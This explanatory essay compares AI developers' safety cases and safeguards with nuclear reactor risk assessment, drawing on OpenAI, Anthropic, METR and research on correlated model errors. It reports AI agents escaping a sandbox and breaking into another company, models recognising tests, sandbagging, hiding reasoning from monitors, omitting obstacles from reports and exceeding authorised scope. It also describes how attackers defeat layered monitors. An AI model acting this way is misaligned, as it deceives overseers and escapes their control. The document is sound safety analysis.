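AI developers have no record like the Space Shuttle's, because they often replace a model within months and the catastrophes they worry about most have not happened. They base their safety arguments mainly on the safeguards around each model. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, describes layers of protection but gives no figure for the chance that they all fail. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes risk reports that end in a verdict such as "very low". The research organisation SaferAI has proposed a method much closer to a PRA, which ends in an estimate of yearly damage.

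Some of the safeguards, such as sandboxes and monitors, resemble those at a reactor. A sandbox is a closed computing environment that limits what a model can reach, and monitors are people or programs that watch what it does. Alignment, which means training a model to act as its developers intend, has no real counterpart at a reactor. A pump works the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, but a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use.

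### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the argument for layered safeguards: "If one layer fails, others help prevent harm, limit consequences, or alert us". The company groups its protections into four layers and discusses alignment, sandboxing, monitoring and system-level controls, which are restrictions in the software around the model.

How much OpenAI relies on each layer changes over a model's life. During training it cannot yet count on alignment, so it relies on sandboxing and monitoring. The model can reach more once employees use it for practical work, and more again once the public has access, so alignment and system-level controls matter more at each of these stages. At any one time, then, OpenAI relies mainly on about two of the four layers. It requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

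OpenAI sandboxes its most capable models by training them without live internet access, restricting their privileges, running them on virtual machines and cutting the whole computing cluster off from the outside. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out. This tests the sandbox harder than a monthly check tests a pump, because the attackers resemble the models the sandbox has to contain. But it only shows what those models could do, and the next model may be better at breaking out.

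The argument resembles the single-failure rule in reactor engineering, which also gives no probability. OpenAI's version is looser, because the company promises only that the other layers will "help", not that they will be enough. It does say that it evaluates at each stage whether the combined protections are sufficient.

OpenAI's account shows that the layers depend on one another. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. A monitor can catch a model that writes in its chain of thought that it intends to cheat, but the monitor has less evidence if the model leaves this out. Training therefore affects both how the model behaves and how easily anyone can see what it is doing.

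According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends in its training guidelines that the automated graders that score a model's work should not see its reasoning. If they did, the model could earn better scores by writing harmless-looking reasoning, so an attempt to improve alignment would weaken the monitoring.

The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI can now halt further output from its research models within 35 seconds of a command. This stop control sits in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a research project's own shutdown procedure fails. That makes it more independent, a bit like the shunt trip at Salem, which worked when the other device had jammed. But it still depends on the monitors, because nobody will give the command if they miss the problem.

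OpenAI has some evidence that the monitors work. In July 2026, its agents escaped a sandbox and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI later ran its new monitoring system on the recorded activity. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. This was a fairly easy test because OpenAI had expanded the monitoring after that incident. Better evidence came in September, when network isolation failed during a training run and the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes.

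### From a list of practices to a safety case

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, proposing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, the kind of structured argument that the Nimrod had. OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and admitted that making such a case as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

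This is an admission that the list of what can go wrong may be incomplete. A list made for one AI model may be out of date for its successor, whereas Rasmussen's team could study Surry for three years while the plant stayed more or less the same.

The guidelines recommend that developers track how often a model recognises that it is being tested and set a threshold that blocks further training. They also recommend records that nobody can alter and a monitoring system that automatically pauses a run when it raises a serious alert. Setting a threshold beforehand is valuable because it makes a bad result harder to dismiss. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and they list good practices without explaining why those practices together make a model safe enough. By November OpenAI was describing safety cases as a process it had introduced.

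OpenAI's own people do most of the checking. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The group can therefore advise against a release but cannot stop it. Outsiders test some of the parts. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes evaluations of the model's alignment by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, and the institute also evaluated how well monitors can follow the model. As with the checks of single reactor systems, good results on each part would not show how often the parts fail together.

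### Anthropic's pilot report

In a risk report, a developer starts from a harm and examines how a model could cause it. In its *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic (2025) assessed Claude Opus 4 for what it calls sabotage risk, the risk that a model acting on its own, against its developers' intentions, contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. The report does not cover harm that people deliberately cause with the model's help. Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible".

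The conclusion rests largely on three claims about Opus 4:

- it is unreliable at very complex tasks, especially those that take more than tens of minutes of independent work;
- on complex tasks it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when told to;
- it is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next.

For the claim about hiding, Anthropic used several tests, including SHADE-Arena. The model gets an ordinary task and a harmful side task, and must complete both without a monitor noticing the harmful one. When Opus 4 could reason at length before acting, it could not avoid mentioning the side task in its reasoning. Anthropic was not highly confident that the tests showed the best the model could do.

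The analysts then examined nine pathways to catastrophe. In one, the model deliberately does poor work on safety research, and in others it plants flaws in code, copies itself to outside computers, or skews decisions inside a government. For each pathway, they judged how much reassurance came from the model's limited abilities, its apparent goals, the company's ability to detect and respond, or something specific to that pathway. This is roughly an event tree that uses verbal judgments instead of numbers. The evidence was strong against plans that need long, reliable and secret work, and weaker against single harmful acts. Anthropic was least able to rule out a model leaking company secrets to harm its developer, though that pathway also leads least directly to catastrophe.

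Anthropic summed up the case as resting on four pillars: the model's limited abilities, its lack of consistent dangerous goals, its similarity to earlier models that people know well, and monitoring and security that are incomplete but useful. It warned that the risk could rise substantially if any one of these became much weaker.

The warning is hard to reconcile with the usual hope that any one of several safeguards could prevent a catastrophe alone. If that were true of the four pillars, losing one should matter little while the other three remained in place. Anthropic evidently thought that safety depended partly on each of them.

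Anthropic's warning is about one pillar at a time, but its reasoning shows how several could fail at once. It wrote that its fairly simple safeguards and alignment tests were effective partly because the model's abilities were limited. A more capable model would be better at sabotage, harder to monitor and better at hiding its goals, and it would probably resemble earlier models less. In the language of reactor studies, growing capability is a common cause of failure. Anthropic wrote that models in the fairly near future might be able to defeat many of its tests and safeguards on purpose. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which the report did not cover, had already shown signs of knowing when someone was testing them.

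The three claims also support one another. For each claim, Anthropic asked whether the model could have faked the evidence. Part of the answer for the claim that Opus 4 cannot hide its reasoning was that such a deception would take skills the model lacks, which relies on the claim about complex tasks. If, for illustration, each claim has a 5 percent chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the probability that all three are wrong is 1 in 8,000. If an error in one claim instead makes each of the others wrong half the time, the probability is 1 in 80.

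Anthropic gave no such figures. It wrote that nobody understood the pathways well enough for its staff to agree on a precise probability. That is more candid than printing numbers reluctantly, as the Brookhaven group did, but readers cannot tell whether "very low" means one in a thousand or one in a million.

In 2025, Opus 4 had not reached the capability level at which Anthropic's policy would have required such a report, so an unfavourable conclusion would not automatically have stopped anything.

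### What METR accepted and what it doubted

Anthropic asked METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, to review the pilot. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was very low. It accepted the claim about complex tasks and "mostly" accepted the other two. It listed some problems but thought none was serious enough to overturn the conclusion.

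Anthropic had argued that a deceptive model would have revealed its deception somewhere in its written reasoning. METR's main objection was that a model may not need to write down a simple motive, particularly if training has discouraged it from doing so. Anthropic had admitted that its training of Opus 4 probably had some of this effect. Opus 4 could therefore "in theory" be doing a good deal of what METR called instinctual misaligned reasoning without the tests detecting it.

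METR still thought this unlikely, because of experience with earlier models and because Opus 4 had limited abilities. When the evidence about the model's goals weakened, the reviewers relied on two of the other pillars. That was reasonable for Opus 4, but it will be less reassuring for each more capable model.

Some of METR's smaller objections were about evidence. Anthropic had cited how easily users could trick Opus 4 as a sign of limited ability, but METR thought this showed almost nothing about how well the model could do complex tasks. METR also thought the model might manage hour-long software tasks if someone paid for a very elaborate setup, such as running 1,000 attempts and taking a vote. It also rejected the argument that a scheming model would gain little by pretending to be weak, pointing out that such a model might be waiting for a better opportunity.

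METR also asked Anthropic to specify which evidence was critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if that evidence were wrong. A fault tree identifies such evidence automatically, unlike a list of reassuring facts.

METR agreed that the list of nine pathways is complete enough for low risk on them to indicate low risk overall. That may well be right, but the students and mechanics who looked at shortened fault trees found it hard to notice what was missing. METR's agreement is therefore weaker support than its detailed work on the three claims.

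Anthropic changed the report in response to METR's review. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor issues and 6 significant ones. The final version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of the issues. METR also persuaded Anthropic to describe, in general terms, some redacted information about how Opus 4 differed from earlier models.

Outsiders can check only part of this. METR saw unpublished documents, interviewed employees and had Anthropic fill in a checklist of assumptions its case depended on, but could not publish the answers. Readers have to trust METR's judgement that the redactions were reasonable, and METR itself had to trust some of Anthropic's statements. For example, it thought the company had not given enough information to show that its training would prevent a model from underperforming on purpose.

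### Later reviews

METR was less comfortable with the report on Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. It again agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but it found weak reasoning in several places and thought some supporting claims needed more analysis and experiments. It mainly worried that the model may have recognised the alignment tests as tests. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed, which suggested there was more to find.

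METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A developer cannot have that evidence when it decides whether to release a model. The evidence is also limited for rare events. Eight weeks without an incident would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only rates above about one incident every three weeks. Millions of harmless conversations are stronger evidence if each carries the same risk, but sabotage that prepares for a later catastrophe might cause no visible incident for a long time.

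So the verdict on Opus 4.6 was about the same as on Opus 4, but the support for it was weaker. The pattern seems to have continued. In October 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz headed one item in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low."

Under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in February 2026, Anthropic plans to report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months. It has also said it will "work towards a practice of" getting public outside reviews. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reads these as plans, not commitments, because the company can change them at any time.

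In November 2026, METR published an 11-week investigation into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, a six-month-old risk report is as far behind the newest model as an eleven-month-old report would have been before October 2025.

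This investigation is clearer evidence than the earlier reviews that METR can reach conclusions a company may not welcome. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took her colleagues' findings as a sign that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy. Anthropic had not yet published its view but promised to do so within weeks.

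But METR also said that the published version leaves out some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would help others go faster. By contrast, anyone could try to follow the calculations in the Reactor Safety Study, although Lewis and colleagues had trouble doing so.

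### Putting numbers on a scenario

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, criticize AI companies for setting thresholds for what a model can do but not for how much harm is likely to follow. Their method, developed at SaferAI, estimates that harm in six steps. They have tried it mostly on cyberattacks.

An analyst first chooses scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack. The categories they suggest give 560 combinations, so the analyst keeps a small set that is plausible, resembles past attacks or gives AI an important role. The next step breaks each scenario into quantities that someone can estimate:

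attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

In a made-up scenario, 100 groups each attempt 10 attacks a year, and each successful attack costs $1 million. An attempt has to get through four steps, with chances of 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5, so it succeeds 2 percent of the time. The baseline risk, meaning the expected damage without AI, is therefore $20 million a year. For real scenarios, the analyst estimates the baseline from historical rates, incident reports and expert advice.

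The remaining steps add the AI model. The analyst picks a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing models, and ranks its tasks by difficulty. Experts then estimate, for example, how likely it is that a criminal group with full access to a model could complete a given step of the attack if a particular task is the hardest that the model can reliably solve. Each expert gives a best guess, a low and a high value, and a level of confidence. They discuss the answers and estimate again. Because few people know both AI and the field in question, Murray and colleagues also try using language models as extra experts. Finally, a computer draws values from the estimates many times, as Rasmussen's team did, to produce a range for the total.

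If AI raises the chance of success at each of the four steps by half, the damage in the example grows fivefold, to about $101 million. If the experts' new figures are all a fifth too high, the total is about twice what it should be.

Dependence between steps can matter even more. Suppose an attack has four steps, and half the groups attempting it are skilled and succeed 90 percent of the time at each step, while the other half succeed 10 percent of the time. Multiplying the average of 50 percent across the four steps gives an overall chance of about 6 percent. The true overall chance is about 33 percent, because the same groups tend to succeed at every step. Murray and colleagues partly guard against this by choosing one type of attacker for each scenario, from hobbyists to the best-equipped states. They also avoid steps whose outcome would send the attack down a different path. This keeps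 the estimates manageable, but the model then cannot represent an attacker who is blocked at one point and finds another way in, unless the experts allow for it in their answers.

Read literally, the phrase "full access" assumes that the developer's own safeguards, such as a refusal to help with attacks, have failed. The resulting damage figure is therefore conditional on an assumed failure, as in WASH-740.

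Murray and colleagues tested whether their reviewers were paying attention. They gave one cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to check, having falsified three of them and the reasons given for those three. He objected to all three. This is a good idea, and few of the reactor studies seem to have tried it. But a test of one expert proves little, and it cannot show that the other nine probabilities were right.

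They acknowledge that there are too few data on harm from AI to validate the models properly. Still, critics can test a numerical prediction. If a model predicts that damage from cyberattacks will rise tenfold and it does not, analysts can find the mistake, whereas nobody can refute a prediction that damage will rise "significantly". Such testing works best for harms that happen every year. For a catastrophe that has never happened, analysts could check some of the inputs but not the total, as was the case for Rasmussen.

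They also point out that when a safety case attaches probabilities to its claims, high confidence in the conclusion requires extremely high confidence in every claim beneath it. If a case needs ten independent claims and each is 95 percent certain, the chance that all ten hold is only about 60 percent. Murray and colleagues think their own method can still support confident conclusions because it carries each expert's uncertainty through to the result. That seems optimistic, since Rasmussen's team did the same and the Lewis group found its uncertainty range too narrow.

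### The same questions for each

| Question | OpenAI's layers | Anthropic's pilot report | Murray and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint failure | One layer fails and the others help | One pillar weakens; nine pathways to harm | An attack gets through every step |
| Dependence | Monitoring relies on readable reasoning | Limited ability makes other safeguards effective | Analysts avoid steps that change the later path |
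| Probability | None | "Very low", with no agreed figure | A range for yearly damage |
| Room for a bad result | Yes, OpenAI has held back a model | Yes, but little depended on it | Yes, SaferAI has no model to release |
| Outside check | Tests of the model by two organisations | METR, with unpublished evidence | Subject experts |

The methods have different gaps, so they could be combined. Murray and colleagues estimate the damage once attackers have full access to a model, and suggest using such estimates as evidence in a safety case. A developer is in the best position to estimate how often attackers get that access. Combining the two estimates would give a risk figure of the kind Kaplan and Garrick had in mind. But the developer would need to estimate the chance that several of its safeguards fail against the same attacker, and OpenAI does not give that estimate for its layers, nor does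 Anthropic for its pillars.

### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that the company had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI later cited Astra as an example of a model it holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. The company had put the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol on sale.

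OpenAI's decision to give up a release it had planned for the following month is, by the likelihood test, some of the best evidence that its assessments do more than reassure, because a company that approved every model would not have made that decision. But the decision came after a summer of incidents, when a bad result was unusually hard to ignore, so it is little evidence of what the company would do in a quieter year.

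Other interruptions are weaker evidence about the assessments because incidents prompted them. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release and was keeping its largest planned run on hold while it tested its safeguards at a smaller scale. After network isolation failed in September, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家. These pauses show that the company will act after something goes wrong, whereas an assessment is supposed to find the problem beforehand. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has cited the delay of its Mythos model as one of the costly steps the company took for safety.

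About seven weeks after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls the company's new frontier model. OpenAI published the release's safety document, the *GPT-6.2 System Card*, on 17 November 2026, and Mowshowitz quotes its main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well on most alignment tests as GPT-6 Astra, released in September, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at getting past monitors that read its reasoning.

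Those comparisons are all with GPT-6 Astra, so they do not show whether OpenAI fixed the fault that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. This was more than a repeat of the same test, because the model had changed and OpenAI says it applied its strongest safeguards yet. But a model can also pass because it has become better at recognising tests, which would make its alignment results and the evidence from its reasoning less reliable. Mowshowitz expects monitors that read a model's reasoning to lose most of their value soon, but he grants that for now they can catch some attempts at sabotage or escape when they also have access to its actions.

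## Whether AI safeguards fail together

Extra safeguards add little to the safety of an AI model if they fail under the same conditions as the ones it already has. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, therefore ask which safety techniques share weaknesses. They know of no earlier study of the question.

### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai compare seven ways to make a model safe through its training or design. They leave out monitoring and safety testing, so their comparison does not cover the sandboxes and monitors that OpenAI relies on.

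Three of the techniques train a model on judgements of its work, which come from people (human feedback), from another model that follows written principles (AI feedback), or from a supervisor less capable than the model it trains (weak-to-strong generalisation). In debate, two models argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker models, and a stronger model learns from the combined result. Representation engineering looks for patterns inside a model that are associated with a trait such as honesty, and adjusts those patterns. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict but have no goals of its own.

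A failure mode, for Dung and Mai, is a condition under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. They consider these:

- developers are unwilling to pay the technique's cost in money or performance;
- capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly;
- models learn early in training to fake good behaviour;
- models collude with one another;
- training on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave broadly;
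- checking a piece of work is hardly easier than doing it;
- a model draws the wrong general lesson from its safety training.

| Technique | Vulnerable to | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | All except cost and collusion | |
| AI feedback | All except cost | |
| Weak-to-strong | All except cost | |
| Debate | All except early faking and cost | Cost |
| Representation engineering | Early faking, wrong lesson | |
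| Scientist AI | Cost | Capability jumps, collusion |
| Iterated amplification | Cost, wrong lesson | |

AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation have the same six failure modes, and human feedback has five of them. Debate and representation engineering share only one failure mode, so Dung and Mai want more research on combining them. The first three techniques are also among the easiest to add to the way companies train models today, so developers who choose techniques for convenience will tend to combine ones with the same weaknesses.

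Dung and Mai fill in the table by argument, without experiments. For example, they reason that human feedback is not prone to collusion because it involves no second model. They call the result "highly exploratory and uncertain", and some entries don't match the paper's text. The text says that iterated amplification may be prone to both faking and collusion, but the table lists it as prone to neither.

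Knowing that two techniques share a failure mode is also not enough to work out how strongly their failures are correlated. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that models learn to fake good behaviour early, and that two techniques each fail half the time if this happens and never otherwise. Each then fails 5 percent of the time. Both fail 2.5 percent of the time if their failures are otherwise unrelated, and 5 percent if they always fail together. If their failures were fully independent, both would fail 0.25 percent of the time. The table would look the same in all of these cases, and also if early faking were so rare that it hardly mattered.

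### Models that make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) addresses a narrower question, whether different language models give the same wrong answers. It compares the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a public leaderboard. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. Each question has three wrong answers, so picking among them at random would produce a match a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42 percent, against 13 percent by chance.

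Choosing models from different companies does little to reduce shared errors. After allowing for accuracy and other features, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on their errors only about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies on Helm, and 7 points more often on the other leaderboard. Accurate models agreed on their errors more than inaccurate ones, even across companies. A Google model and one from a company called Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two, and a buyer seeking independent opinions could not have predicted the overlap from the company names.

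Some of this agreement may come from the questions. Models can all choose the same tempting wrong answer, and a mistake in the answer key makes two correct models look as if they share an error. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) addressed the first problem by using other models to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers were. Across 38 models and ten families of benchmarks, pairs of models still shared more errors than tempting answers would explain.

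They also found that two models tended to share fewer errors when they put text together differently, as measured by how much a compression program could save by handling both models' texts together. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared error fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the least similar. That is a useful reduction, but the least similar pairs were still above chance. Differences in the meaning of the models' answers to open-ended prompts made almost no difference to shared error.

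The trend over time is more worrying for anyone who hopes that better models will check each other better. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from the fact that two accurate models must agree a lot. If each is right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, they are both right or both wrong on 82 percent of questions. A fair measure of similarity counts only the agreement beyond that:

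(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two models are both right or both wrong on 91 percent of questions, the result is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure to account for which wrong answer a model favours and how strongly. They then sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each band. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this similarity, and they do not claim to know the cause.

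Nearly all of these results come from exam questions. Two models that share a misconception about chemistry may not miss the same sabotage, so the numbers should not be used directly in a safety case. They do make it hard to assume, without evidence, that models fail independently.

### When one model checks another

A model that grades answers from its own knowledge will pass a wrong one if it would have made the same mistake. Suppose the grader would miss half of the questions that the first model gets wrong. If the two choose the same wrong answer on 60 percent of the questions they both miss, as on Helm, the grader passes 30 percent of the first model's errors. If the grader chose at random among three wrong answers on those questions, it would pass about 17 percent.

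Goel and colleagues tested this by using nine models as judges, without giving them an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as 71 percent correct and Llama-3.1-70B as 67 percent correct. On the multiple-choice versions, which have known answers, the Llama model scored 51 percent and the smaller Qwen model 41 percent. All nine judges favoured models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after accounting for those models' accuracy.

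Adding judges does not help much if they are alike. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked how the second related to the first, for example whether it followed or contradicted it. A standard formula converts the average correlation between the judges' errors, here 0.391, into an equivalent number of independent judges:

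9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

The nine-judge panel's majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for its best single member. A majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error rates should have been right about 94 percent of the time. All nine judges agreed in 319 cases and were wrong in 29 of them. An answer counted as right if it matched the choice of most of 100 people. Those people often disagreed, so some of the answers counted as errors are probably fair readings of ambiguous sentences.

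Kohli's panel included models as old as GPT-4o. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked three newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, to choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and two models made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. So when one model was wrong, another was also wrong about 60 percent of the time. By comparison, under the standard model, the second breaker at Salem had a 19 percent chance of failing after the first.

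Small open models were far less accurate in the same tests, at about 66 percent, but their errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the leading models. The chance that two judges are both wrong is

*p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + ρ√(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)*p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>))

where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are their error rates and ρ is the correlation. With the averages that Hossain and colleagues report, this gives:

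| Pair of judges | Error rates | Both wrong, if independent | Both wrong, at the measured correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two leading models | 8% and 8% | 0.6% | 4.8% |
| One leading, one small | 8% and 34% | 2.7% | 3.6% |

By this estimate, the best judge to pair with a leading model is one that is wrong a third of the time, provided that both must approve before anything goes ahead. This pairing raises a great many false alarms. If the judges vote instead, accuracy can matter more than independence. A majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3 percent of the time, compared with 91.5 percent for a mixed panel of six leading and five small models.

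Judges of different kinds may still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a "decision model" from another company, though the paper covers only two decision models.

The sources that monitors read may matter as much as which models they are. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, studied monitors that approve or block payments. Three excellent models that check a payment against the same forged e-mail can all be fooled by it. But if one reads the invoice, another the company's own record of the supplier and a third the supplier's website, a forgery in one source fools only the monitor that reads it. Zanolini tested twelve small models from four families, divided among three such sources. Every reliable way of getting a fraud approved worked through one source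 and affected only the monitors that read it. Four larger models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, showed the same pattern, although Zanolini had not fixed the plan for that part in advance.

A rule that required approval from readers of at least two sources blocked 0.9 percent of correct payments. The best rule that only counted votes blocked 7.4 percent and was no safer. The result is similar to the lesson of the Browns Ferry fire, where five cooling systems depended on cables that ran through one room. The rule applies only where independent records exist, as they do for payments. The second source is less obvious for a monitor that has to judge whether a model is doing poor safety research on purpose.

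### Two failures of containment

AI's closest equivalent to a reactor precursor is an event in which a developer's containment failed and only the other safeguards remained. OpenAI had two such events in 2026. In July, its agents escaped a sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, and in September, network isolation failed during a training run. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August, OpenAI said it was tightening sandboxing, network access and permissions across its research systems after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal cyber testing.

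The two events provide different evidence about joint failure, despite looking alike. In July, OpenAI did not yet have the monitoring system that later detected the escape in the recorded activity. The July event is therefore mostly a case of a weak or missing safeguard, and it can't be used to estimate how often the new monitors will fail when the sandbox does.

The monitors passed a real test of that in September. This is encouraging, but one success in one attempt rules out only failure rates above 95 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

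Testing can itself make safeguards fail together. Testers measure hacking ability by asking a model to attack things, so they can't fully rely on its reluctance to attack as a second safeguard. The test weakens one safeguard just when it puts the most strain on another, much as a melting reactor core both defeats the cooling and threatens the containment. Network settings shared by many tests can also be a common cause of failure, because one mistake in them exposes every test that uses them. If an outside company sets up tests for several developers, its mistakes could affect all of those developers.

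To use such events as the NRC uses precursors, an analyst would need to know whether each safeguard was working, had failed, had been switched off for the test or had never been installed. A report that a model "got out" doesn't distinguish between these. If someone switched a safeguard off, its absence reflects the test's design and isn't evidence that the safeguard fails when it is on.

### Opponents who look for the gap

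An attacker can search for requests that get past several safeguards at once, and so might a capable model trying to evade its safeguards. Equipment failures, such as a valve sticking when a pump has also failed, involve no such search. Suppose a set of monitors misses one harmful request in a million. Ordinary users would hardly ever send a request that the monitors miss. Someone who could submit a million different harmful requests would have a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through by luck alone, and attackers also learn from failed attempts.

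Failure rates from ordinary use can be badly misleading about how a safeguard will perform under attack. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. Given one harmful and one harmless prompt, it would rate the harmful one as more suspicious about 93 percent of the time, but it blocked none of the prompts that an automated attacker wrote to evade it. The strongest safeguard they tested, a separate model that screens prompts and answers, let through 3 percent of one kind of attack and 19 percent of another, though the second attacker had only a thirtieth of the search budget. Alotaibi and Ahmed also cite McKenzie and colleagues, who defeated a series of safeguards by breaking its stages one after another.

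Attackers, unlike pumps, may be caught. If each failed attempt has a 1 percent chance of getting the attacker shut out permanently, the chance of making 1,000 failed attempts without being shut out is about 1 in 23,000. Persistence therefore helps only when failure has few consequences, for example when an attacker can open new accounts or practise on a copy of the model. Defenders benefit from adding consequences for failed attempts, even if they cannot make any single layer stronger.

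METR suggested that a scheming model might wait for a good opportunity. Such a model would make few failed attempts that anyone could notice, so a clean record would be weaker evidence of future safety than it is at a nuclear reactor.

### Safeguards that change with each release

Data on joint failures go out of date much faster for AI safeguards than for reactors, because a developer may replace the model, the monitor and the training method within a year. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that a safeguard's strength, and how much it differs from the other safeguards, depend on the particular combination of safeguards, attacker and model. When they switched to a model that was better at refusing, one safeguard stopped helping on the same inputs. Both models date from 2023, so the study's exact figures are a poor guide to any current product.

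If more capable models make more similar mistakes, as Goel and colleagues found, a correlation measured on last year's models will also tend to understate the dependence among this year's. The evidence is mixed, though. When Hossain and colleagues tested models on judging which response is safer, the errors of three Gemini models were hardly more alike than those of the small open models.

However, AI safeguards are arguably much easier to test, vary and repair than reactors. A developer can run a thousand simulated escapes overnight, but nobody can stage that many real emergencies at Surry. OpenAI failed to prevent a break-in in July, but by September it had a monitor that caught a similar failure in minutes. The payment study has an even clearer example. After one planted note, only the models reading a single source still approved correct payments, so, contrary to prediction, no rule for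 combining the twelve models' decisions could be both safe and reliable. Adding a simple program that compares the fields of a payment and is unaffected by persuasive text fixed this for every attack Zanolini had measured.

The reply is convincing for failures that a developer can reproduce. It is weaker for failures that appear only in real use, or only when a model believes that nobody is testing it, because a faster test cycle will not find them any sooner. Each repair also restarts a safeguard's track record, so a monitor rewritten last week has only a week of use behind it, although it may well be better than the old one.

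### What to measure

The most useful experiment is to run the same cases past every safeguard and record which ones fail on each case. That is less common than it sounds. Alotaibi and Ahmed write that the literature on language-model security recommends layers everywhere but had not measured, for any pair of safeguards, whether they fail on different inputs. They separate three quantities that are easy to confuse:

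| Question | What the tester does |
|---|---|
| Can an attacker get the same harmful requests past each safeguard? | Tailors a separate attack to each one |
| Does one prompt get past both? | Gives the same prompt to both |
| What gets past the whole system? | Attacks all the safeguards at once |

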